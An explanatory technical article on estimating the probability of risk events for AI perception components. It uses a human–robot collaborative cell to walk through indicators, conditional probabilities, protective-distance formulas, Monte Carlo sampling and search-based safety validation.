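# Combining indicators and operating conditions into the probability of a risk event in safety analysis of AI components

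## What is being estimated, and from which inputs?

In safety analysis, engineers work out what can go wrong with a machine, how probable that is and how much harm would follow. For an ordinary part such as a relay, they can usually get the probability from records of past failures. This is harder for an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as software that spots people in camera images, because how often it errs depends heavily on its surroundings. Engineers therefore observe conditions such as whether anyone is near the machine, how bright the light is and how fast things move, and try to estimate from them the probability that something dangerous happens.

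### A robot cell

*Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (Camilli, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) uses a small, fairly typical example. A learned classifier uses camera images to identify objects on a conveyor belt by colour and shape, and a robot arm drops each one into the matching bucket. The robot learned the task from human demonstrations. An operator stands beside it to check the sorting and intervenes with gestures when it goes wrong, so the operator's hands and the moving arm share the space around the belt.

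To keep the operator safe, software compares the gap between person and robot with a protective distance while the cell runs. The protective distance grows as the arm speeds up. The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work next to people.

A *situation* is a set of circumstances in which a given risk can arise. In the cell, one situation is "close interaction". An *indicator* is a measurable sign that the situation holds, here "human and robot are in a shared space", which is either true or false. The *risk event* is the change that harms a goal of the system. Here, the distance becomes insufficient, which endangers the goal of avoiding contact. The engineers need an *event condition*, a test on something measurable, to decide whether the risk event has occurred. In the cell, the test is whether the distance has dropped below x, the protective distance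 at that moment. Because x depends on the arm's speed, 40 centimetres can be enough next to a slow arm but too little next to a fast one.

The last term is *domain feature*: a quantifiable property of the environment that affects what the AI component perceives or does. Camilli and colleagues give the operator's speed, from 0 to 2.0 metres per second, and the arm's, from 0.5 to 2.0. In a companion article by the same team, Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, add illuminance, the amount of light falling on a surface, with a range of 100 to 10,000 lux. (An office desk gets around 500.)

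Illuminance is a single number that a light meter can measure, a simulator can set before it renders an image, and a factory manager can change by installing lamps. The model receives pixels instead, perhaps millions of numbers per image, and nobody can write down which combinations of them amount to "a dim hall". Average pixel brightness is not a reliable substitute for illuminance, because a camera raises its gain and lengthens its exposure in poor light, as Feng and Zhou (2026) point out in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*. The image can therefore look reasonably bright when the hall is dark, but these adjustments add noise and can blur a moving hand.

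In one simulated run, Adigun and colleagues raised a harmless-looking feature, the speed of the conveyor belt, from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second, which led to the risk event. The arm had to move faster to keep up, so the protective distance grew, and the operator's left hand ended up too close to the arm while partly hidden from the camera.

### Per encounter, per hour, per shift

"The probability of insufficient distance" is not yet a well-defined quantity, because it leaves open what the probability is *per*. Take an encounter to run from the moment the operator reaches into the shared space until the hand is out again, and suppose that a log of 10,000 encounters looks like this (the numbers are invented):

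| Light | Encounters | Distance too small | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Bright | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% |
| All | 10,000 | 18 | 0.18% |

The bottom right figure is a probability per encounter, calculated by dividing events by opportunities. Adams (2017), in *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, a short NASA note, calls data of this kind demand-based and adds a correction commonly used when no failures have been observed. The correction adds half a failure to the failure count and one to the number of attempts, so 0 failures in 1,000 attempts gives about 0.05% rather than zero.

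If the operator reaches in 20 times an hour, the cell also has a *rate*: 20 × 0.0018, or 0.036 events per hour. And from a rate one gets the probability of at least one event over a period:

probability = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

For an eight-hour shift, the probability of at least one event is 1 − exp(−0.288), about 25%. The term exp(−rate × time) is the probability of no event in the whole period, and the formula subtracts it from one. Multiplying rate by time gives 29% for the shift, which is close, but it gives 144% for a 40-hour week, where the formula gives 76%. The product can exceed 100% because it is the average number of events, here 1.44 a week, rather than a probability.

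The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that past events do not affect future ones. Neither assumption holds exactly in a factory, because the light fades towards evening and an operator who has just had a fright will be more careful for a while.

So 0.18%, 0.036 and 25% all describe the same cell. Anyone comparing two published figures has to check the unit first.

### Likelihood and severity

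None of these numbers measures how bad the event would be. The distance can become too small and the arm can still stop before it touches anyone. Contact with an arm moving at 2.0 metres per second can do more harm than contact at 0.5 metres per second, even if both happen equally often.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines risk as "a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury" and requires manufacturers to estimate both. They must also consider hazards that may appear later, when a machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour in ways its makers intended. The quantity estimated here is the probability alone, which safety engineers usually call likelihood. Severity is needed only when several risk events are combined into one total.

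ERA's *Likelihood*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the definition of likelihood in the risk management standard ISO 31000, which is the "chance of something happening", whether measured or guessed, in numbers or in words. The standard uses "likelihood" rather than "probability" because English speakers tend to hear "probability" as a strictly mathematical term.

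Statisticians, however, use "likelihood" to mean how probable the observed evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Suppose a warning system raises an alarm in 90% of the cases where the distance is about to become too small. To a statistician, 90% is the likelihood of "too small" given the alarm. The probability that the distance is about to become too small, given the alarm, is a different quantity and could be 2% if the system also raises many false alarms. A clearer name for the statistician's quantity is the probability of the evidence. Both senses can appear in one document. Adams, for example, lists likelihood as an element of risk on the first page and has a "likelihood function" on the second.

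### Conditional probability and independence

The table already contains conditional probabilities. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the share of the B cases in which A also happens. In the log, P(too small | dim) is 10 out of 2,000, or 0.5%. The order matters, because P(dim | too small) is 10 out of 18, or about 56%. Bayes' rule converts one into the other.

Two things are *independent* if knowing one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Suppose half of the encounters in the log involve a red object, and so do 9 of the 18 risk events. Then P(too small | red) is 9 out of 5,000, or 0.18%, the same as for all encounters, so colour is independent of the risk event. Light is not, since the risk event is five times as likely in dim encounters as in bright ones.

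For independent events, the probability that both happen is the product of the two probabilities. Many safety calculations go wrong by applying this rule to events that are not independent. For example, the factory might install a second camera on the other side of the belt. Each camera misses 5% of hands in bright light and 30% in dim light. One encounter in five is dim, so each camera misses 10% of hands overall. If the misses were independent, both cameras would miss the same hand in 10% × 10% = 1% of encounters.

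The true figure is 2%. Both cameras miss in 30% × 30% = 9% of encounters in dim light and 5% × 5% = 0.25% in bright light, and weighting these by one fifth and four fifths gives 2%. The cameras do not influence each other, but a miss by the first is evidence that the light is dim, which makes a miss by the second more likely. Once the light level is known, a miss by the first gives no further information about the second. This is *conditional independence*, in which two things give no information about each other once a third is known. Multiplying the cameras' miss rates is therefore valid within each light level, but not after averaging the rates over both levels. Dim light here is a *common cause*, one condition that makes several components fail together.

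### The same detector in different places

The overall 0.18% in the log is a weighted average:

P(too small) = P(too small | dim) × P(dim) + P(too small | bright) × P(bright)

If the same cell is moved to a factory that runs mostly at night, where 70% of encounters happen in dim light, the probability per encounter rises to 0.38%, more than double, even though the arm, the classifier and the operator are unchanged. A probability of this kind describes a situation together with a mix of conditions, so it is a mistake to quote it as a property of the robot.

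Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build this into their definition of reliability for a classifier. Their measure is the probability of misclassification per random input:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is an input such as an image, I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and Op(x) is the operational profile, which describes how probable each input is in actual use. λ is the same weighted average as before, but over a continuous range of inputs instead of two kinds of light. It changes when the profile changes, even if the classifier stays the same. For the same reason, the simulations of Adigun and colleagues do not directly give a probability. Their search steers towards violations, which is a sensible way to find dangerous cases, but the share of violations among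 the runs will overstate how often they happen in actual use.

Feng and Zhou tested an ordinary colour-camera detector on driving footage, and it found 47% of people in well-lit frames and 38% in low light. A detector whose sensor pixels report only changes in brightness found 50% and 69%. At these rates, if one person in ten at a site appears in low light, the first detector would find about 46% of people overall and the second about 52%. If nine in ten do, the figures are 39% and 67%. The dark and bright frames come from different scenes, so light may not explain the whole difference in detection rates.

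These figures are also per person per frame, and a person stays in view for many frames. Misses are almost certainly not independent from frame to frame, because a person in dark clothes in a dark corner is still there in the next frame. If they were independent, a detector that misses 53% of persons would miss the same person in ten consecutive frames with a probability of only 0.2%.

The fall can be much steeper. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) trained three person detectors for search-and-rescue drones on clear daylight images. When they darkened the test images to about 4.5% of the original light, all three detectors found nobody. On 300 real night images, the detectors found 2 of 759 people.

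Test data can hide a severe drop in performance if it includes few examples of the conditions that cause it. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) plotted a detector's performance on real photographs against the light on each person. The curve was nearly flat, but very few of the photographs were really dark. They then darkened images of 500 well-lit people step by step, simulating the sensor's noise, and the detector's score fell steadily until it detected nobody. They kept the camera's gain fixed, so a camera that adjusts its gain would keep working at lower light levels. Still, an analyst with only the first plot would have concluded that illuminance hardly matters.

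Operating conditions also include the people present. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors for fairness and found higher miss rates at night than by day, and for children than for adults. The gap between children and adults widened in the dark. A miss rate measured among adult factory workers would therefore not apply to a street outside a school.

### Before operation and during it

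Engineers want these probabilities at two different times, and the inputs differ accordingly.

At design time, the analyst does not know what the light will be at any given moment, so they have to assume a mix of conditions and average over it, which is how the 0.18% was obtained. That number helps to decide whether the cell can go into service or needs better lamps first. The average can look acceptable even when the risk in one condition is not, so it makes sense to check the 0.5% for dim light as well. A cautious engineer may design for the worst case, which here means running the arm slowly all day in case the light is dim.

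At runtime the light meter gives a reading, so the analysis can use the matching row of the table. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* for moving part of the safety work to runtime. Risk, they write, is "always conditioned on the operational situation", and a machine that can identify its situation can keep working where worst-case assumptions would have stopped it. In the invented log, four out of five encounters happen in bright light, so the arm could run at full speed for most of the day.

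Some runtime systems output a class instead of a probability. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for human-robot work that classifies the current state as safe, warning or danger from the measured distance. Excessive force or speed can only make the class more severe. The class is enough to trigger a stop, but it cannot be multiplied by an encounter rate, such as 20 per hour, to estimate how often a risk event will occur.

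Runtime estimates also depend on the sensors being right at that moment. Suppose the indicator "human and robot are in a shared space" comes from the same camera that fails in the dark. Vinaykumar and Kamasani call such a failure silent because the detector's output is the same whether it has missed everyone or nobody is there. The indicator would read false, and the estimated probability would drop towards zero while a hand that the camera cannot see is next to the arm.

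## How does a risk model link indicators and features to a risk event?

Camilli and colleagues took the terms situation, indicator and risk event from RiskML, a modelling language. Siena, Morandini and Susi originally designed it for companies that want to build open-source software into their own products (*Modelling Risks in Open Source Software Component Selection*, 2014). Such a company usually has no contract with the developers, who may lose interest and stop maintaining the code. But the project's records are public, so the company can look for early signs of trouble by counting code changes, open bugs and forum posts.

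A RiskML model is a diagram that connects indicators to situations, situations to risk events, and risk events to goals. It has six kinds of link:

| Link | Connects | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicate | indicator to situation | more evidence that the situation holds | recent forum posts indicate an active community |
| Expose | situation to event | event more likely | low activity exposes the company to the death of the community |
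| Protect | situation to event | event less likely | strong interest in the project protects against it |
| Increase | situation to event | consequences matter more | the company must maintain its product for years |
| Reduce | situation to event | consequences matter less | a plug-in design makes the component easy to replace |
| Impact | event to goal | goal harder to achieve | the company can no longer support its customers |

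In the robot cell, "human and robot are in a shared space" indicates close interaction. Close interaction exposes the cell to insufficient distance, which impacts the goal of avoiding contact.

Only the indicate, expose and protect relations affect an event's likelihood. Increase and reduce change what Siena and colleagues call its significance, which is roughly severity. For simplicity, they average likelihood and significance into a single "exposure", which therefore can't be used in place of likelihood. An event that cannot happen (likelihood 0) but would be disastrous (significance 1) gets an exposure of 0.5, the same as an event with 0.5 on both. Multiplying likelihood by significance would give 0 for the first event and 0.25 for the second.

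### From a raw measure to a score

An indicator in RiskML has a value between 0 and 1, but raw measures come in bugs, days or lux. A *transformation function* converts one into the other. Costal, Gross and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying the Impact of OSS Adoption Risks*, a paper with all three RiskML authors on board, give a simple one for a raw measure x:

score = 1 − 1/(x + 1)

A count of 0 gives a score of 0, a count of 1 gives 0.5 and a count of 9 gives 0.9. The score never reaches 1, and each additional unit adds less than the one before. In their example, a project closes 4 feature requests a month and has 3 pending, which the function would turn into scores of 0.8 and 0.75.

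The score depends on the unit of time. A rate of four closed requests a month gives a score of 0.8, but the same rate expressed as 48 a year gives 0.98.

This function would be useless for the robot cell. Light levels from 100 to 10,000 lux would all score between 0.990 and 0.9999, and the score would rise with the light, whereas the danger rises as the light fades. The maximum arm speed, 2.0 metres per second, would score only 0.67. An analyst could instead set the score for "dim" to 1 at 100 lux and below and to 0 at 500 lux and above, with a straight line in between, so that 300 lux scores 0.5. Costal and colleagues allow for this by expressing an indicator relative to reference boundaries, and they mention more sophisticated functions that use statistical parameters. Somebody still has to choose the boundaries, and the choice affects every number calculated from them.

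### From scores to the event

Each link has a weight. The score travels along the link and gets multiplied by the weight, and where several links arrive at the same node, the node takes the largest product:

value = max(w₁ × v₁, w₂ × v₂, …)

Siena and colleagues work this through for two inputs with values of 0.8 and 0.4, each with a weight of 0.5. The products are 0.4 and 0.2, so the node gets the larger value, 0.4. The weight is their default, and they leave open how to choose a better one.

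The second input does not affect the result here. It could rise from 0.4 to 0.8 and the result would still be 0.4, and ten inputs at 0.8 would give the same result as one. This is an advantage when two indicators respond to the same cause, such as dim light, because the rule does not count the same evidence twice. But if a pressure mat and a light curtain both detect a person by entirely different means, the second detection should make an analyst more confident, and the rule ignores it.

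The modeller can also join the two inputs with AND or OR before they enter the link. According to the text of the paper, AND multiplies the values and OR takes their sum minus their product, which are the rules for independent probabilities. But a table in the same paper gives different formulas: apparently the average for AND, and one minus the average for OR. With the same two inputs and the same weight, the node gets:

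| Way of joining 0.8 and 0.4 | Value at the node |
|---|---|
| Two separate links, largest product | 0.40 |
| AND, product | 0.16 |
| AND, average | 0.30 |
| OR, sum minus product | 0.44 |
| OR, one minus the average | 0.20 |

The last formula is presumably a misprint, because its result falls as the inputs rise. Even without that formula, the choice of rule changes the result by a factor of almost three.

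If the node is a situation, the model passes its value on to the event in the same way. For example, a value of 0.4 for close interaction becomes 0.2 for insufficient distance at the default weight. Each link at this weight halves the value, so adding another situation between the indicator and the event halves the final number even if nothing in the factory has changed.

Evidence can also count against a statement, so RiskML keeps two values for each node, one for the evidence that the statement is true and one for the evidence that it is false, instead of subtracting one from the other. In an example from Siena and colleagues, a closed door is some evidence that the door is locked, and a key in the keyhole is some evidence that it is not. In their numerical example, a third input of 0.6 with a weight of −1 gives the node a value of 0.6 against, alongside the 0.4 in favour. Keeping the values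 separate also ensures that the calculation ends even if the links form a loop, because neither value can fall while it runs.

For example, pending feature requests suggest that outsiders cannot contribute to the project, and closed requests presumably suggest that they can. At the default weight, the score of 0.75 becomes about 0.38 for "no possibility of contribution", and the score of 0.8 becomes 0.4 against it.

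### Is the result a probability?

Siena and colleagues say that their evidence values are not probabilities. They define evidence as a degree of confidence that something is true, and warn that their results are meaningful only for comparison. Unlike probabilities, the values for a statement and its opposite need not add up to 1. For the goal "final product maintained", XWiki, a program for building wikis, got 0.38 in favour and 0.5 against.

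Even when the numbers are used only to compare options, they do not always show which is best. Siena and colleagues compared XWiki with two other wiki programs on that goal. DokuWiki was worst on both counts, with 0.1 in favour and 0.6 against. MediaWiki, with 0.3 in favour and 0.4 against, had less evidence than XWiki both for and against meeting the goal. The choice between MediaWiki and XWiki depends on how the company weighs the two kinds of evidence.

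Scores like these can still be useful. Kifetew, Morandini and colleagues used RiskML to check the software licences in a European research project (*Goal-aware Analysis of Software License Risks*, 2017). They counted 194 open-source components in 25 modules and fed 17 licence indicators, such as the number of components under a given licence, into the model. The analysis identified five licence violations. A person can confirm such a violation by reading the licences, so the score only needs to show where to look. Kifetew and colleagues do not report how many violations the analysis missed, and they consider it generally difficult to find correlations between indicators, risks and goals. This difficulty is more serious for the robot cell, because nobody can find out how often the distance becomes too small by reading a document.

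To turn a score into a probability, analysts must compare it with how often the risk event occurred. Suppose the software had stored a score for each of the 10,000 encounters in the cell's log, 0.2 for 7,000 of them and 0.4 for the other 3,000, and that 7 of the 18 risk events fell into the first group and 11 into the second. Then a score of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 0.1%, and a score of 0.4 to about 0.37%. Both probabilities are far below the scores, and the probability almost quadruples when the score doubles.

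After this step, the number is a real estimate, but only for the mix of conditions in the log. Because the rule keeps only the largest product, a score of 0.4 may come from bad light in one encounter and from a fast arm in another. The 0.37% is an average over both conditions, so if they are not equally dangerous, it will be wrong in a factory where one of them is more common than in the log.

### Letting experts rate whole scenarios

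RiskML came out of RISCOSS, an EU-funded project on the risks of adopting open-source software. The project also had a second method for deriving risks from measures, which Franco-Bedoya, Franch and colleagues (2014) describe in *RISCOSS*. The project team prepares scenarios, some real and some simulated, each a list of values such as the bug-fixing time and the number of code changes per week. Experts rate the risk in each scenario from their own experience. The team then uses the ratings to build a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. The network can then take the measures of a new software project and return a probability for each possible rating.

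The RISCOSS example is timeliness, or whether a community delivers new releases on schedule. RISCOSS calls this a "risk indicator", but in the robot cell's terms it is closer to a situation. The example uses seven measures: the time to fix bugs, the time to fix critical bugs, the number of code changes per week, and four that describe when developers make changes, down to the hour. The network divides each measure into three or four bands. For bug-fixing time, the boundaries are 14, 44 and 74, presumably in days. Timeliness has five levels, and each starts with a probability of 20%.

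Rating whole scenarios has an advantage over weighted links because the expert can take combinations into account. For instance, the expert may decide that slow bug fixing hardly matters in a project whose code changes every hour. A rule that keeps only the largest product cannot represent such combinations.

It also requires a lot of work from the experts. Four measures with three bands each and three with four bands each give 5,184 combinations, which is too many for them to rate. For most combinations, the probabilities have to come from the structure of the network and from statistical assumptions.

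The network returns a proper probability distribution, since the figures for the five levels add up to 100%, but each figure is the probability of a rating. If the lowest level of timeliness gets 60%, experts would probably judge this community to be slow. Finding out whether its releases are late 60% of the time would require checking the release dates, because the experts may all share the same wrong idea about what makes a project late.

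The same procedure could work for a robot cell, with safety engineers rating scenes such as "dim hall, arm at 1.5 metres per second, operator reaching in". They could probably put the scenes in a sensible order, but it is harder to see how they could tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.5% by looking at a scene. In the invented log, those are the probabilities for bright and dim light.

*The RISCOSS Platform for Risk Management in Open Source Software Adoption* (Franch, Kenett and colleagues, 2015) describes the project's software, which contains both the weighted links and the Bayesian networks. Experts assess and revise the links between measures and risks. A company can use the software to explore a decision before making it, or to monitor a component it has already adopted and receive an alert when an indicator crosses a limit. These two uses correspond closely to design time and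 runtime in the robot cell.

### What changed for AI components

Camilli and colleagues added domain features to RiskML because the language could not represent conditions such as illuminance, which affect how well a camera-based component handles a situation but do not show that the situation holds. In their model, the indicator shows that the operator is in the shared space, and the features describe how the conditions vary while the operator is there. They treat the impact, or severity, of every event in the model as high unless the analyst specifies it, so the risks differ mainly in likelihood.

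Their diagram contains a second situation, online training, in which the robot learns during operation. Online training exposes the cell to the risk event "poor AI quality", which affects the goal of accurate learning. The two risk events are probably not independent. Adigun and colleagues point out that a badly trained classifier can make the arm move unexpectedly, which could make the distance too small. A modeller can draw this connection in RiskML as an expose link from one event to the other.

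Adigun and colleagues also made the event condition a formal part of the language, which may be the more important change. In the 2014 model, "the community will die" had no test attached, so it was unclear what to count. A sensor can check "distance below the protective distance" in every encounter, so one can count how often the condition holds and calculate a frequency.

Camilli and colleagues say only that the thresholds and the probability distributions of values, for single indicators and features or for a combination of them, determine how likely the risk event is. This is true, but they give no formula for the combination. They also don't say whether the largest weighted score still determines the result, as in the original RiskML. That rule would fit badly because the protective distance depends on the arm's speed. The rule would use only the distance or the speed, whichever scored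 higher, but the danger depends on both together.

Both papers suggest ways to get a number from simulated runs. Camilli and colleagues look at the range of feature values that tend to produce the risk event, and treat a wider range as a sign of higher likelihood. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it ignores how often the values occur. If glare above 5,000 lux is dangerous but happens once a year, it matters less than a narrow dangerous band around 200 lux in which the cell operates every evening.

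Adigun and colleagues fit a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features, to the simulated runs. They use it to estimate how likely a violation is for each combination of answers. In their example, a violation is very likely when illuminance is below 100 lux. Elsewhere they suggest a range of 100 to 10,000 lux for this feature, which would have excluded the worst conditions from the model. The tree combines features, but the search for violations biases its likelihood estimates upwards.

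The same thresholds and separate distributions of speed and light can give different probabilities of the risk event, so a risk model also needs a formula for combining them. Suppose the arm moves fast in 30% of encounters, the light is dim in 20%, and the distance becomes too small exactly when both are true. If speed and light are independent, the probability of the risk event is 30% × 20% = 6% per encounter. If the factory runs the arm fast only in daylight, the probability is 0%. If the arm always runs fast when the light is dim, perhaps because the evening shift has to catch up, it is 20%.

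## How do thresholds and value distributions give a probability?

Probability theory has the formula that the extended RiskML lacks. An event condition sorts all possible combinations of feature values into those that meet it and those that don't, and the probability of the risk event is the total probability of the combinations that meet it. For a fast or slow arm in dim or bright light there are only four combinations, which an analyst can add up by hand. Speeds vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral:

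P(event) = ∫∫ I(h, r) f(h, r) dh dr

Here h is the operator's speed and r is the arm's speed. I(h, r) applies the threshold and is 1 if the two speeds meet the event condition and 0 otherwise. f(h, r) represents the distributions and describes how probable each pair of speeds is. Dong and colleagues' formula for a classifier's misclassification rate has the same form, but the condition is that the classifier gets the input wrong.

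The function f is the joint distribution of the two speeds. If the speeds are independent, the analyst can obtain f by multiplying their separate distributions. Otherwise, the analyst also has to find out how the speeds vary together.

### The protective distance

To apply this to the robot cell, the analyst needs the protective distance as a function of the two speeds. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, reproduce the formula from ISO/TS 15066, which adds up six distances. The last column shows the invented values for the example below, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds:

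| Distance | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's movement | operator's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) | 0.4 × h |
| Arm's movement before it brakes | arm's speed × reaction time | 0.1 × r |
| Arm's movement while it brakes | stopping distance | part of 0.2 m |
| Intrusion | how far a hand gets into the monitored field before the sensor reacts | part of 0.2 m |
| Error in the operator's position | sensor tolerance | part of 0.2 m |
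| Error in the robot's position | measurement tolerance | part of 0.2 m |

The operator's speed has four times the weight of the arm's because the operator keeps moving until the arm stops, while the arm moves at full speed only until it starts to brake.

The AI component affects several of these distances. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, located people with neural networks and measured how long the system took to slow the robot down. The delay includes taking the image, running the network, working out positions in space and changing the speed. It is longest when something happens just after the camera has taken an image, because most of the steps then have to run twice. If the operator moves at 1.6 metres per second, each extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds 16 centimetres to the protective distance. The distance also increases if the network locates people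 less precisely.

The legal status of the formula changed in 2025, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published a new edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for robot cells. The new edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066 and has an annex on the separation distance. The annex is normative, so a cell that uses this kind of monitoring must follow it to conform to the standard. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, consider this a significant tightening because they regard ISO/TS 15066 as "merely informative". ISO/TS 15066 is still available (ISO, 2016), but ISO has listed it as "to be revised" since June 2025.

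The specification allows engineers to use the formula with either the speeds that the sensors measure at each moment or an assumed worst-case speed for the operator. The usual assumption is 1.6 metres per second, or 2.0 when the distance is below half a metre, according to Bricher and Müller. The choice changes the definition of the risk event. In the example, with an assumed operator speed of 1.6 metres per second, an actual distance of 0.9 metres is too small whenever the arm moves faster than 0.6 metres per second. If the arm's speed is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 2.0 metres per second, this happens 93% of the time, even if the operator is standing still. The calculation below uses the measured speeds and gives much lower figures.

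The protective distance depends strongly on the speed assumed for the person. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15 seconds, so the person's movement contributes 18 centimetres. At 1.6 metres per second, it would contribute 37 centimetres. The paper also records how long the robot was closer than the protective distance in each experiment, which directly measures how often the event condition holds.

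### A worked example

Suppose that the operator's speed is uniform between 0 and 2 metres per second, meaning that all values in the range are equally probable, and that the arm's speed is uniform between 0.5 and 2. The ranges are those of Camilli and colleagues, but the uniform distributions are an assumption. The actual distance is 0.9 metres. The distance is too small when

0.4h + 0.1r + 0.2 > 0.9, or h > (7 − r)/4

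The event occurs if the operator exceeds a speed limit that falls from 1.625 metres per second when the arm is at its slowest to 1.25 when it is at its fastest. At arm speed r, the probability that the operator is above the limit is (1 + r)/8, which runs from 19% to 37.5%. If the two speeds are independent, the analyst can average this probability over all arm speeds. The average arm speed is 1.25 metres per second, so the probability of the event is 2.25/8, or 28%.

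Suppose the speeds rise together, perhaps because both follow the pace of the conveyor belt. One number u between 0 and 1 then fixes both, with h = 2u and r = 0.5 + 1.5u. The condition holds when u is above 0.68, so its probability is 32%. If instead the arm slows down as the operator speeds up, so that r = 2 − 1.5u, u must be above 0.77 and the probability is 23%.

The probability can be lower or higher than in these two cases. An operator faster than 1.625 metres per second always triggers the event, and one slower than 1.25 never does. Between those speeds, the result depends on the arm's speed. The probability could therefore be as low as 19%, if the arm is always slow enough to avoid the event at those intermediate speeds, or as high as 37.5%, if it is always fast enough to trigger it. An analyst who knows only the two separate distributions cannot narrow the range further.

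The range is fairly narrow because the example simplifies the braking. An arm that brakes evenly from 2 metres per second to a standstill in 0.3 seconds travels 0.3 metres, which is more than the whole fixed part of 0.2. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, use a formula in which both the stopping time and the stopping distance grow with the arm's speed. With the same reaction time, a deceleration that stops the arm from 2 metres per second in 0.3 seconds, and 0.1 metres for intrusion and measurement errors, the results are:

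| Protective distance | Speeds independent | Rise together | One rises as the other falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stopping time and distance | 28% | 32% | 23% |
| Both grow with the arm's speed | 18% | 30% | 0% |

In the second row, the operator's speed is multiplied by a time that depends on the arm's speed, so the protective distance exceeds 0.9 metres only when both speeds are high at once. If they are never high together, the risk event never occurs, but assuming independence would put its probability at 18%.

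The probability of the event also depends on the shape of the distributions. An operator who stands at a belt probably moves slowly most of the time. If the probability density of the operator's speed falls linearly from its maximum at 0 to zero at 2 metres per second, the probability of the event drops from 28% to 8%, with the same ranges and threshold. This calculation again uses the simpler protective distance and independent speeds.

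So far the distance has been fixed at 0.9 metres. With uniform, independent speeds, the probability is 53% at 0.7 metres, 4% at 1.1 metres and zero from 1.2 metres upwards, because 1.2 metres is the largest protective distance that the example allows. If the operator spends half the time at 0.9 metres and half at 1.1 metres, the average is 16%. This again assumes that speed and distance are independent. People may well slow down when they get close to a moving arm, which would lower the average.

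The indicator "human and robot are in a shared space" is one more factor to multiply by. If the space is occupied 60% of the time and the probability is 28% while it is occupied, the overall probability is 0.6 × 28%, or about 17%. This is correct only if the speed distributions describe the occupied periods. Arm speeds from a whole shift would give the wrong result if the arm runs faster when nobody is there.

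Both 28% and 17% are shares of time, or equivalently probabilities at a randomly chosen moment, not probabilities per encounter. The probability per encounter is usually higher, because an encounter contains many moments and the risk event occurs if the distance is too small at any one of them. Calculating the per-encounter probability requires a model of how the speeds change from one moment to the next.

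### Monte Carlo simulation

The example needs only a few lines of algebra because its condition is simple. When a neural network has to spot a hand in an image, nobody can write I as a formula, but a simulator can evaluate it for one combination of feature values at a time. In *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer draws many random combinations according to f and checks whether each one leads to the event. The estimated probability of the event is the share of draws that led to it. BMW's stochastic simulation for an automated car follows the same principle.

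The estimate varies from one set of draws to the next. Its standard error, the typical size of this variation, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true probability and n the number of draws. For p = 28% and 1,000 draws this is 1.4 percentage points, so about 95% of such estimates would fall between 25% and 31%. Because of the square root, an error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many draws.

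For rare events, the error has to be small compared with the probability itself. An error of 1.4 percentage points is acceptable when the probability is 28%, but it makes the estimate useless when the probability is 0.1%. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of one in 10^r with a relative error of 10% takes about 10^(r+2) draws. For the probability of 0.18% per encounter in the robot cell's log, that is about 55,000 simulated encounters. If each takes ten seconds to compute, the full simulation takes more than six days.

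A simulation of a rare failure will usually produce no failures if it uses too few draws. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) reports 30 simulations, each with 4,000 draws, of a structure with a failure probability of about 1.5 in 100,000. In 29 of them no failure occurred, and a careless reader could conclude from any one of these that the structure cannot fail.

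The standard error measures only sampling error, so more draws cannot correct a wrong input distribution. In the example, a million draws from uniform distributions would give a probability of 28.1% with a standard error of less than 0.1 percentage points, but that figure would still be more than three times too high if the operator mostly moves slowly. The simulator can also be wrong, for instance if its images of a dim hall contain less noise than a real camera's.

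### Searching for violations

Since random draws seldom produce a rare event, engineers often use a search algorithm that learns from each simulation where to look next. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes three tasks for such algorithms: finding any failure, finding the most probable failure, and estimating the probability of failure. An algorithm that is good at finding a failure may be useless for estimating the probability of failure.

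*Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) compares search with random sampling in a simulated robot cell. The cell had three deliberate safety flaws, such as a laser scanner field that was too narrow, and an algorithm controlled a virtual worker. Each sequence of movements had eight steps, and each step combined one of five walking movements with one of six upper-body movements, which gives about 656 billion possible sequences. The algorithm received a higher reward the closer the worker came to the robot and the faster the robot moved.

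Each method had 200 sequences per test run to find a collision. Random sampling succeeded in 14 of 30 runs. Two versions of the search succeeded in 28 and 29 runs, and they generally needed fewer than half as many sequences. But the search missed a flaw that the researchers had planted, so finding nothing doesn't prove that a cell is safe.

These success rates also do not indicate how often a worker would be hit. Huck and colleagues adapted the algorithm from earlier work that also rewarded probable behaviour, but they removed that reward because they wanted to find hazards regardless of their probability. The random sampling chose every movement equally often, but real workers presumably walk straight ahead more often than they turn sharply while leaning to one side.

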